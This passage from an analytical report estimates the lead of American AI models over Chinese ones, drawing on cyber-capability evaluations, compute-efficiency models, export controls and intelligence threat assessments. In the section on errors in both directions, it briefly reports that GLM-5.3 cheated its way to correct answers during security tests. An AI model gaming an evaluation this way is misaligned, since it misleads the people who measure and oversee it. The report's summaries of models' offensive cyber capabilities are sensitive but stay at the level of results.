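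A rule like this can turn a tiny difference in scores into several months of lag. In late 2025 the Chinese model Qwen3-Max had 145.3 points and OpenAI's o3, released in April, had 146.8, which put Qwen3-Max eight months behind by mid-December. With half a point more, it would have counted as equal to o3. The lag would then have been measured from the next stronger American model, probably xAI's Grok 4, released in July, and would have been about five months. Half a point is well within the error, since Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Qwen3-Max ran from 140 to 153. Statistical error is therefore a bigger problem for a single day's reading on this index than for CAISI's test of V4 Pro, though an average over three years is much steadier.

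Epoch AI also measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and it finds this lag close to the Chinese one because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. The open-weight lag was about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, or eight index points, which it compared to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, released about eight months apart. A similar distance in points can correspond to different lengths of time because the frontier moves in jumps. When a closed model makes a large jump, open models are suddenly many points behind, but their lag in months only starts to grow from that day.

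Large jumps in capability make the usual figures a poor forecast. When DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview in January 2025, it closed a gap that had lasted 4.3 months, but that figure did not show how long the gap to the best model of January 2025 would last. AISI similarly cautions that its estimate of 4 to 7 months does not predict when open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose gains in cyber skill in April 2026 were among the largest it had seen.

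*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that it is a mistake to measure every generation of models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Today's models all score near the top on a test from 2023, and the models of 2023 all score near the bottom on a test from 2026. CAISI and Epoch AI reduce the problem by linking old tests to new ones through models that have taken both. But comparisons between distant years, such as between the 14-month lead in 2024 and the four-month lead in 2026, are still less reliable than comparisons within a year.

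### First success and reliable success

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, looked almost level with the American frontier when it came out on 16 July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The best score before Fable 5 took the lead five weeks earlier was 56, so by yaroslavvb's rule K3 was about five weeks behind. Interconnects' *kimi k3 the open weights escalation* more cautiously estimated that K3 had cut the gap from a disputed six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks.

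Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI then tried K3 on cyberattacks, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports very different results. One test was "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on which GLM-5.2 had stalled. The model starts with access to a company's network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

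An American model first completed all 32 steps in April 2026, in three of ten attempts. K3 first did so in July, in one of ten, which puts it three months behind when measured by first success. But by July the two best American models succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. On average they reached step 28.5, while K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 step 11.

The date of a first success also depends partly on luck. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of attempts has a 40 percent chance of at least one success in ten, and a model that succeeds in 20 percent has an 11 percent chance of failing all ten. With so few attempts, the less able model could succeed first.

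K3's results on the other test, ExploitBench, are harder to attribute to luck. The testers give the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and ask it to build the strongest attack it can from each. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 only about once in 75 runs of the test. So K3 had matched the American models' first completed network attack within three months, but in July nobody could yet measure its lag in arbitrary code execution, because K3 had not achieved it.

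Whether an attacker needs one success or dependable success depends on the target. AISI estimated that one attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. If K3 costs about the same, ten attempts would cost less than $500. One success in ten is enough against a company that does not notice the nine failures, but an attacker needs a model that usually works the first time if the company would notice. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even the American models' success rates would probably be lower against a well-run network. An analyst has to choose between the two thresholds before measuring the lag.

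By late September, Chinese models were building complete attacks too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could do so without human help, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic benefits if people believe open Chinese models are dangerous, but independent evidence supports the finding. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Neither test was ExploitBench, so they do not show how GLM-5.3 would have done on the 41 flaws on which K3 failed.

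### Errors in both directions

Release dates are easy to find, but a lead begins when a developer first has a capability. The correction is simple:

true lead = measured lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

Adding ChinaTalk's two-month correction to a measured lag of seven months gives a true lead of nine months. If Chinese companies began to hold back their models for three months longer than American companies do, the same measured lag would mean a true lead of four months. This second case is hypothetical, but it is worth watching because Anthropic reports that Chinese companies now keep their best models private.

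Models that are not released publicly cause a similar error. CAISI's May comparison covered only public releases, which left out Mythos Preview. Its July comparison included Mythos Preview, which scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Omitting an unreleased American model makes the lead look too short, while omitting a Chinese one makes it look too long. Testers know about some unreleased American models because the companies give them access, but they are much less likely to learn about Chinese ones.

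Weak elicitation, or failing to get a model's best performance, mostly makes the lead look longer than it is. AISI says it made no special effort to get more out of the open models and probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI used a prompt Z.ai supplied for the mathematics tests, and GLM-5.2's scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Owners of private benchmarks often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and subtle hosting faults can lower the scores. This could explain a little of the difference between public and private tests.

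The amount of computing a model is allowed during a test can matter much more. When Lyptus raised the limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens (the small units of text that models process), the length of hacking task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A low limit penalises whichever model would have made better use of the extra tokens, which may not be the American one. American models also often decline to help with hacking, so the lead would look too short if testers counted refusals as failures. CAISI avoids this by testing versions with the companies' outer safeguards switched off.

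Leaked test questions usually make the lead look too short, because they help Chinese models more on public benchmarks. But OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and any help from that would make the lead look too long. Cheating during a test can also distort the result. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes cheating in tests by the security company Irregular. If graders count answers obtained this way as genuine, GLM-5.3 seems closer to the frontier than it is, unless American models cheat as often.

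These errors differ in size. Moving from public to private benchmarks lengthens the lag by about four months, and ChinaTalk's correction for release dates adds about two. AISI considers its own underestimate slight. On balance, the errors with estimated sizes therefore suggest that public scores understate the American lead. The main reason for doubt is that Chinese developers may have strong unreleased models, which none of these tests can detect.

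### Why a gap in percent is not a lead

Some widely quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index has put it at 2.7 percent. In The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence says it fell from 15 percent earlier in 2026 to 9 percent in May and 3 percent in October. The 3 percent figure comes from LiveBench, a public benchmark on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4.

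The percentage gap between two models depends mainly on how hard the test is. In the same month, V4 Pro scored 3 percent below GPT-5.5 on one of CAISI's mathematics contests and 44 percent below it on PortBench. Strong models all score near 100 percent on easy tests, so the gap shrinks as both countries improve, even if the lag in months stays the same.

Percentages of an ability score are worse, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. V4 Pro's score of 800 is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's 1260. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink that gap to 20 percent without changing the odds of success or the lag in months. Converting any of these percentages into a lead in months requires finding out when the leader had the follower's present score.

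Gaps in index points need the same treatment. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives V4 Pro 52 points and GPT-5.5 60, which sounds closer than CAISI's eight months. Scores from different versions of the index also aren't comparable. Kimi K3 scored 57 in July, and its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 47 in November, presumably because Artificial Analysis had revised its tests in between.

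### Readings from the autumn of 2026

Sullivan put the American lead at about six months on 5 October, as The Harvard Crimson reported, but gave no method. In September Epoch AI had tested models on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, which require visual and spatial reasoning, and found open models about seven months behind. On 16 October it published *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which Barry reports that GLM-5.3's cyber skills were at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier. That gap is a little longer than the five months between Mythos Preview's announcement and Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic looked at whether the model had one particular ability, while Epoch AI looked at its score on an index, and a follower can acquire a dangerous skill before it catches up overall.

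The longest recent figure for the lead, about nine months, is a forecast. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late November) suggests that tighter limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap to that length from between three and six months. The article treats Epoch AI's cyber result as if it covered intelligence in general. It also reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index, 18 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. That measured gap is large, but nobody has yet converted it to months by finding when an American model first reached K3.1 Pro's score on the revised index.

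Six to seven months is therefore the best-supported estimate of the lead for released models in the autumn of 2026, though it covers only cyber skills and one test of spatial reasoning. CAISI's last overall comparison, in July, also found a lead of six months, using a set of tests that left out the puzzles that had counted heavily against V4 Pro. The private benchmarks suggest a lead closer to nine months.

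## How long a lead lasts

Chinese developers have lately needed six to nine months to match American models. But a hospital with a nine-month repair programme needs to know how long it will be before an adversary has the newest American capability. Analysts can forecast that by extending past lags, measuring how long particular capabilities went unmatched, comparing the two sides' computing power, or asking experts. The forecasts range from a few months to more than two years, largely because nobody knows how fast the cost of copying a capability falls.

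### Past lags and matched capabilities

The easiest way to forecast how long a lead will last is to extend past lags. Based on Epoch AI's record since 2023, a model released today could be expected to keep its lead for about seven months, though anything from 4 to 14 months would be unsurprising. This method assumes that the causes of past lags will persist, including Chinese companies' access to chips and to American models. A government therefore can't use it to predict what would happen if it cut off either kind of access. The record is also short, covering only three years and a few generations of models.

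Analysts can instead measure the lead one capability at a time. Chinese developers took 14 months to surpass GPT-4, a little over four to match o1-preview, about three to complete the simulated network attack for the first time, and five to produce a model that builds working attacks by itself. The average is about six and a half months, but it excludes the capabilities that followers have not yet matched, which are likely to be the hardest.

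Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they solve it by counting the months those patients have survived so far. Suppose, for illustration, that two more capabilities have gone unmatched for 6 and 10 months. The leader has then held the six capabilities alone for a combined 42 months, and followers have matched four of them, which is one match per 10.5 months. If the chance of a match is the same every month, a new capability has a 42 percent chance of staying unmatched for the nine months the hospitals need. Leaving out the two unmatched capabilities would have lowered that estimate to 25 percent.

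The chance that a follower matches the leader probably changes from month to month, since a follower rarely matches anything in the first few weeks. The count also depends on what the analyst treats as a match. For example, Kimi K3's three months for the network attack should be included only if a first success is enough.

### From computing power to months

Predicting the effect of a policy requires a model of what causes the lag. The simplest one has two inputs. Let k be the leader's advantage in computing power, so that the follower has 1/k as much. Let g be the yearly gain in efficiency, meaning that better algorithms and data allow a developer to reach the same capability a year later with 1/g of the computing power. After t years the requirement has fallen to 1/gᵗ of what the leader used. The follower can meet it once gᵗ = k, which gives

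t = ln k / ln g

Anthropic's *2028* cites a study that puts the American advantage at about 11 to 1 if the US government tightens its restrictions. With k = 11, published estimates of g give very different waits.

| Yearly gain g | What the estimate covers | Wait before the follower matches the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | First stage of training only, 2012 to 2023 | 26 months |
| 6 | Frontier models, leaving out distilled ones | 16 months |
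| 16 | Cheapest model at each level of ability, median | 10 months |
| 60 | Cheapest model at each level of ability, weighted average | 7 months |

Anthropic's target is 12 to 24 months. The formula gives 12 months when g is 11 and 24 months when g is 3.3. The company may not have reasoned this way, but if it did, it assumed that efficiency improves at the slower end of the estimates.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper that covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes similar estimates of about 3, from open models, and about 4, a guess by Dario Amodei. Much recent progress has come from later stages of training, such as teaching models to reason at length, so 3 is probably too low for 2026 models.

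*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts g at about 6. It places 179 models on one scale of capability and uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with computing power when the training method stays the same. Capability rose by 0.168 units each time computing power grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Frontier models gained another 0.297 units a year that extra computing power didn't explain. Matching that gain with computing power alone would take e to the power 0.297/0.168, or about 6, times as much each year, which is g. The result depends heavily on the Llama models. One family implies 4, another 5 and the third 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1, at which the follower would never catch up, to 50.

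The technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured more directly how fast the computing power needed for a given capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes successive levels of Artificial Analysis' index and tracks the models that reached each level with less computing power than any before them. The computing power needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, because some of the trend lines depend on a handful of models. A critic commenting on the longer version, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, objected that developers tune newer models to the benchmarks, which makes efficiency seem to improve faster than it does, but agreed that 3-fold a year is too low.

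Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all these estimates and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. MIRI's overall guess is 20. For k = 11, these two guesses give waits of about 12 and 10 months, but Epoch AI's range gives waits of anywhere from 7 months to almost three and a half years.

MIRI's higher figures may suit this purpose better because MIRI set out to measure catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A follower knows the capability is possible and may be able to train on the leader's outputs. Companies at the frontier have neither advantage, so their efficiency may improve more slowly.

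### Where the input model goes wrong

The ratio of 11 to 1 compares two countries, but a capability first appears in one company's model. If, for illustration, five American companies share their country's computing power equally and two Chinese companies do the same, each American company's advantage over each Chinese one is only 4.4 to 1. At g = 6, the wait falls from 16 months to 10. It would be shorter still if the Chinese government put all the country's chips into one project. Other estimates of the national ratio are lower. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts it at roughly 10 to 1, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives America 75 percent of advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 percent, a ratio of 5 to 1.

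The formula also assumes that the follower's computing power stays the same while it waits. If that computing power doubled every year, a 16-month wait would shrink to less than 12 months.

The formula also assumes that developers are equally skilled, which is false. According to Epoch AI's database, DeepSeek trained R1 with about one ninetieth of the computing power that xAI used for Grok 3. Yet R1 came out a month earlier and scored slightly higher. Grok 3 is an extreme case, because many people think xAI used more computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's updated R1 are a more typical pair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and the updated R1 matched its score three months later with about an eighth of the computing power. The formula would have predicted a lag of 14 months at g = 6, and six months even at g = 60.

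The formula also predicts the average lag badly. With RAND's tenfold advantage and g = 6, it predicts about 15 months, twice what Epoch AI has measured since 2023. g would have to be about 50 to give the measured seven months. So either Chinese companies catch up at close to the fastest rate that Epoch AI considers likely, or they have had help that the formula leaves out.

The formula could be too pessimistic about the leader's prospects, because some improvements save proportionally more computing power at large scale than at small scale. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, switching from an older design to a modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sixfold in small training runs and 26-fold in runs 30 times larger. A follower with fewer chips would gain less from such an improvement than the leader.

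### Why copying does not end the leader's advantage

The efficiency gains that let a follower reproduce an old capability also help the leader build a new one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. Its example of the access effect is an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Any small company could afford it by then, but companies with large budgets had moved on to much better systems.

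A lead over one capability can therefore run out while the lead at the frontier persists. On tasks where performance has a ceiling, the lead at the frontier runs out too. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost nothing left to gain and everyone else catches up. On other tasks, Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to stay ahead, and perhaps to widen their lead, because they have raised their spending faster than others. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

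### Smuggled, rented and exported chips

Chinese companies can get more computing power than Chinese factories supply. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is legal because American export law covers selling chips but not renting time on them.

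Estimates of how much computing power China gets through smuggling and cloud rental are rough. City Journal cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist whose median estimate is that smuggling supplied 10 percent of China's AI training capacity in 2024, though the share was possibly as high as 40 percent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could be adding more than 60 percent to China's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two independent estimates of that total, both equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, but claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

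The input model converts such amounts into months of lead. Because it uses logarithms, even large changes in the supply of chips have only a moderate effect on the lead.

| Change in China's computing power | Change in the wait if g = 6 | Change in the wait if g = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Loses smuggled chips that were 10 percent of the total | 0.7 months longer | 0.5 months longer |
| Loses smuggled chips that were 40 percent of the total | 3.4 months longer | 2.2 months longer |
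| Loses rented chips that had added 60 percent | 3.1 months longer | 2.0 months longer |
| Doubles its computing power | 4.6 months shorter | 3.0 months shorter |

Stopping all smuggling would thus add less than a month to the lead, on the median estimate. Closing off access to the foreign data centres looks more valuable, though King's figure is an estimate of what renting could be adding, not an observed amount.

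Legal sales could matter more than either. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could apply for licences to sell China its H200, a powerful chip one generation behind its best. The rules limit the volume to half of what American customers buy, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that with no exports and no smuggling the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut the ratio to between 1.2 and 6.7. At g = 6, the first range corresponds to a lead of 20 to 26 months and the second to a lead of 1 to 13 months. These figures exaggerate the immediate effect, because the actual rules restrict sales and a year's production changes the total stock of chips only gradually.

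The case for selling is that a China without American chips will learn to make its own. Brookings notes that Beijing has attached conditions to H200 imports to keep up its drive for self-reliance, so sales may not weaken that drive much. China is also far from replacing American chips. Developers trained over 90 percent of the notable Chinese language models of 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027, and calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Export controls therefore probably lengthen the lead over the next two or three years. None of these estimates extends to 2036,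 so they don't answer Ding's question of whether the controls would still lengthen it then.

### Distillation, theft and publication

Distillation lets a follower do more with its chips. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of a larger language model's ability and took about 3 percent as much computing power to train. Chhabra's claim that the lead would have been twice as long without distillation requires a much smaller saving. In the input model, with k = 11, distillation would halve the lead if it cut the computing power a follower needs to a little under a third.

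That makes Chhabra's claim plausible but does not confirm it. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data and still found that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so followers can catch up without distilling. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has also argued that distillation explains only part of the Chinese catch-up. MIRI's figures of 16 and 60 probably already include some gains from distillation, because its data include models that may have learned from others' outputs. Shortening a lead based on those figures to account for distillation would therefore count some of the gains twice and make the estimate too short.

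A thief who steals a model's parameters ends the lead that day, whatever k and g are. A forecast can include theft only as a probability. If, for illustration, the chance were 2 percent a month, a lead that would otherwise last 16 months would have a 28 percent chance of ending early. The thief would still need chips to run the model. RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees and notes that a country with ten times its rival's computing power can employ ten times as many, even if their models are equally good.

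Publication used to spread ideas faster than it does now. OpenAI described the design and training of GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues expect methods to spread instead through leaks, employees who change jobs and independent discovery. Publishing a model's parameters gives away more than publishing its design, but it shortens the lead only if the model is better than what the follower has. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored two points lower on Epoch AI's index than the R1 update that DeepSeek had published in May.

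### Whether computing power makes the lead grow

Anthropic expects the American lead to grow if the US government protects it. More computing power allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and as AI models do more of the research, the best models will help build their successors. The company concludes that an advantage in computing power "compounds" into a durable lead in AI.

Part of this argument holds even without automated research, because the advantage in chips may be growing. Feith's *AI American Dream* cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone. If k doubles, the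 lead grows by 4.6 months at g = 6.

So far the lead has not grown, at least in months. Most readings since May 2024 have been about half of GPT-4's 14-month lead. But Ho and colleagues found that the frontier began to move about twice as fast in the spring of 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units of capability a year. Fourteen months at the old speed and seven months at the new speed both come to about 0.4 units, so Chinese models may be no closer to American ones in ability than they were in 2024. This is evidence against a widening lead, and equally against China having been closing the gap.

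Automated research might change this. Economists measure the returns to research with a number r, where each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2 to the power r. If r is above 1, AI systems that do research could improve one another faster and faster, and a small lead might become enormous. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of 1. It thinks runaway improvement is less likely than the estimates suggest, because much of the measured progress may have come from training on more chips rather than from new ideas. If progress does depend on chips, that weakens one half of Anthropic's argument, because AI systems doing research can't race ahead without more chips, but it supports the other half, because the country with the most chips keeps its advantage.

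Even if research does speed up, the lead in months may not grow. Suppose automated research doubles the leader's speed, and the follower automates its own research seven months later. By then the leader's capability lead has doubled. But the follower still reaches every level seven months after the leader did, so the hospitals get no extra time for their repairs. The lead grows in months only if the follower takes longer to repeat each step than it does now, perhaps because it has fewer chips relative to the leader or because fewer ideas leak. Leaks will be hard to stop if followers can use the leader's models. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies already use American models to speed up their own AI research.

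### Asking experts, and the Soviet bomb

Experts can take account of things that formulas leave out, such as rumours about unreleased models or the mood in a ministry. ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 months and Chhabra's 12 to 18 months are expert forecasts that assume Chinese companies can't follow so closely. They are hard to check because that assumption may never come true.

In the argument over MIRI's estimate, the critic predicted how much computing power a developer would need in September 2026 to match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp from a year earlier. The critic's central guess was about a thirteenth of the original amount. MIRI's researcher also thought this quite likely, although the two had disagreed at length about method. For k = 11, that guess implies a wait of 11 months, and the critic's 80 percent range implies 7 to 22 months. Anyone could have checked the forecast, but it relied on a version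 of Artificial Analysis' index that the company has since replaced.

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known test of expert forecasts about a rival's technology. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, told the Secretary of War that another capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it might take 20. In July 1948 the director of the CIA told President Truman that the Soviet Union could conceivably have a bomb by mid-1950, but that the most probable date was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. On 20 September the CIA, not yet aware that the explosion had been a bomb, repeated its forecast of mid-1953.

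Bush and Conant were roughly right and Groves was far off. The CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb was five years away, but the American lead lasted less than 14 more months. Groves and the intelligence agencies paid close attention to uranium, which they believed the Soviet Union lacked. But Soviet troops seized a stock of it in Germany, and miners dug more in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given Soviet intelligence the design of the American plutonium bomb, which Soviet engineers copied. The American government had also published a general account of the project in August 1945. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, judges that without espionage the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952. Those dates fall within the CIA's range, so its forecast was reasonable for a rival that had to work everything out for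 itself.

Forecasts of the AI lead could fail in the same way. An estimate based on how many chips Huawei can make could miss the gains from rented data centres and distillation, just as one based on how much uranium the Soviet Union could mine at home missed the uranium from Germany and the documents from Los Alamos. A copied model would also save more time than a copied bomb design. Soviet engineers still had to spend years building reactors and producing plutonium, whereas a company with enough chips could run stolen parameters within days.

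Unlike the CIA, which had no intermediate results to learn from, AI forecasters get regular feedback. Chinese companies release new models every few months, so an analyst who expected a 16-month lag in 2025 has already had several chances to notice the mistake. Forecasters will get less feedback if Chinese companies keep their best models private. A secret model might also be harder to discover than a bomb, since an American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within a week.

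The CIA's forecast also gave an earliest date, mid-1950, which was about ten months too late. The most probable date, which people remember, was nearly four years too late, so a government would have done better to prepare for the earliest date.

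## What threat assessments of AI say about time

The CIA's 1948 forecast of the Soviet bomb gave an earliest date and a most probable one. A similar forecast for AI would give a planner an estimate of the adversary's timeline, which is half of the calculation. The main public assessments of 2025 and 2026 all treat AI as important, and the American ones identify China as the chief competitor, but none gives a date by which China or anyone else will be able to use AI to cause a particular harm.

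### How analysts build an assessment

Intelligence analysts separate what an adversary can do from what it intends to do. The Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), says China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. Three months later, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, judged that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. The two statements are compatible because the first is about capability and the second is about intent. Someone planning Taiwan's defences would still work to the 2027 date, because leaders can change their plans much faster than a country can build a navy.

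Intelligence Community Directive 203, which governs American intelligence analysis, defines "probably" as a 55 to 80 percent chance and "almost certainly" as a 95 to 99 percent chance. BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say* quotes the 2025 threat assessment as stating that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The phrase applies to the strategy's existence, so the agencies were at least 95 percent sure that China had one, but they could still have given it a one in ten chance of success.

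An analyst's confidence in an estimate depends on the quality of the evidence and is separate from the probability the analyst assigns. Two analysts might both put the chance of a dangerous Chinese model within a year at 60 percent, one using stolen test results and the other using the dates of past releases. A single new fact could change the second estimate a great deal, so a government relying on it should leave a wider margin.

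Finally, each assessment covers a specific period. ODNI's focuses on threats during the next year but covers a longer period for some weapons. For example, ODNI expects the number of missiles that can reach the United States to grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035.

Even a well-made judgement may not be enough to set a lead. If the agencies wrote that within 12 months China would "probably" have a model able to shut down hospitals, that would leave a 20 to 45 percent chance of a later date. It also would not show whether the model was more likely to arrive in the second month or the eleventh. Hospitals that need nine months for repairs would be ready in time only if it arrived in the eleventh. Estimates of the earliest date and the most probable date would help them more.

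### China's aim to lead by 2030

The only year in ODNI's passage on AI is 2030, by which China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader". Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI was far more prominent than in the two previous editions of the assessment, but the 2025 edition already included the 2030 aim. The Chinese government announced that aim in 2017, the year before OpenAI released its first GPT model, so the date does not reflect how fast Chinese developers have progressed since.

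China's 2030 goal is also the wrong kind of date for setting a lead, because it doesn't show when China will acquire a dangerous capability. China could stay seven months behind through 2030, fail to meet the goal and still acquire every dangerous capability in turn. In the hospital case, the adversary can attack while it is still seven months behind. China could also meet the goal without acquiring a new weapon, for example by getting more of the world to use its AI, which the agencies say it is promoting at home and abroad. A planner who mistook 2030 for a deadline would think in March 2026 that defenders had almost four years.

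The agencies write that other powers' progress challenges American competitiveness and security advantages, and that AI could help design weapons, influence cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. They don't specify how capable a model would have to be for any of this. They also write that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", which is an argument for being ahead by some amount.

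ODNI's section on cyberattacks does not mention AI, although testers have measured models more closely in cyber than in any other field. At the Senate hearing on the day of publication, however, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard described an extortion campaign in August 2025 in which the attackers used an AI tool against governments, health care and emergency services, Defense One reported. Models have evidently already crossed some capability threshold for that kind of crime. It would be useful to know which threshold, and how long before the attack a model first crossed it.

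The agencies were more precise about quantum computers than about AI. They defined the threshold as a machine that can break the encryption now in use, stated that no country has built one, and listed the financial, medical and government data it would expose. They called the time frame unclear and gave reasons, including the difficulty of building larger machines. A clear threshold lets readers look elsewhere for a date and begin planning, but the agencies didn't give one for AI.

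### "The timeline is not years, it is months"

The most quoted official statement about time is NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (22 June 2026). In it, the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence within months.

The Five Eyes agencies' statement covers frontier models in general. It does not name a state, a test that a model would have to pass, or a probability. Two news reports added details that are not in the statement. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reported that advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available to the public within the year. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber*, citing the Guardian, reported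 that models capable of taking down governments and businesses were only months away.

CyberScoop's version would have been a real forecast, and events have matched it fairly well. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by late September, three months after the statement. But "months" would have been just as accurate if this had taken 20 months. Hospitals with a nine-month repair programme would finish six months late if the capability arrived after three months, and 11 months early if it arrived after 20.

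The vagueness matters less for the statement's own purpose, which was to get company boards to act. The agencies told them to install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit access to important systems and rehearse for a breach. They acknowledged that none of this was new. A company should do these things whether it has three months or 20, so it can start without a date. But a hospital would need to know roughly how long it has when deciding whether to take its scanners out of service for a week to update them sooner.

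The agencies also warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. This interval is different from a lead, though the two are easily confused. A hospital might have seven months before an adversary gets a certain model, and after that only a few days to install each new fix before someone exploits the flaw. A longer lead would delay the start of that second period but wouldn't give the hospital more time for each fix. The agencies identified operational systems with long update cycles as a particular risk, but didn't estimate how long those cycles are.

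### The Pentagon's report on China

In its report, published on 23 December 2025, the Department of War wrote that Chinese language models had "narrowed the performance gap" with American ones during 2024, but it did not express the gap in months. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) treated the narrowed gap as the main news.

The passages on AI are more informative about what the Chinese army can do with such models. They list helping to write code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda. Hackers linked to the Chinese state had already used AI to scout networks, trick people into giving them access and refine their commands. Most of the uncrewed systems that Chinese firms advertised as using AI, however, still needed people to enter fixed targets beforehand, steer them remotely or provide much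 other input. The AI features shown at the 2024 Zhuhai air show were either promises about the future or modest aids for narrow tasks.

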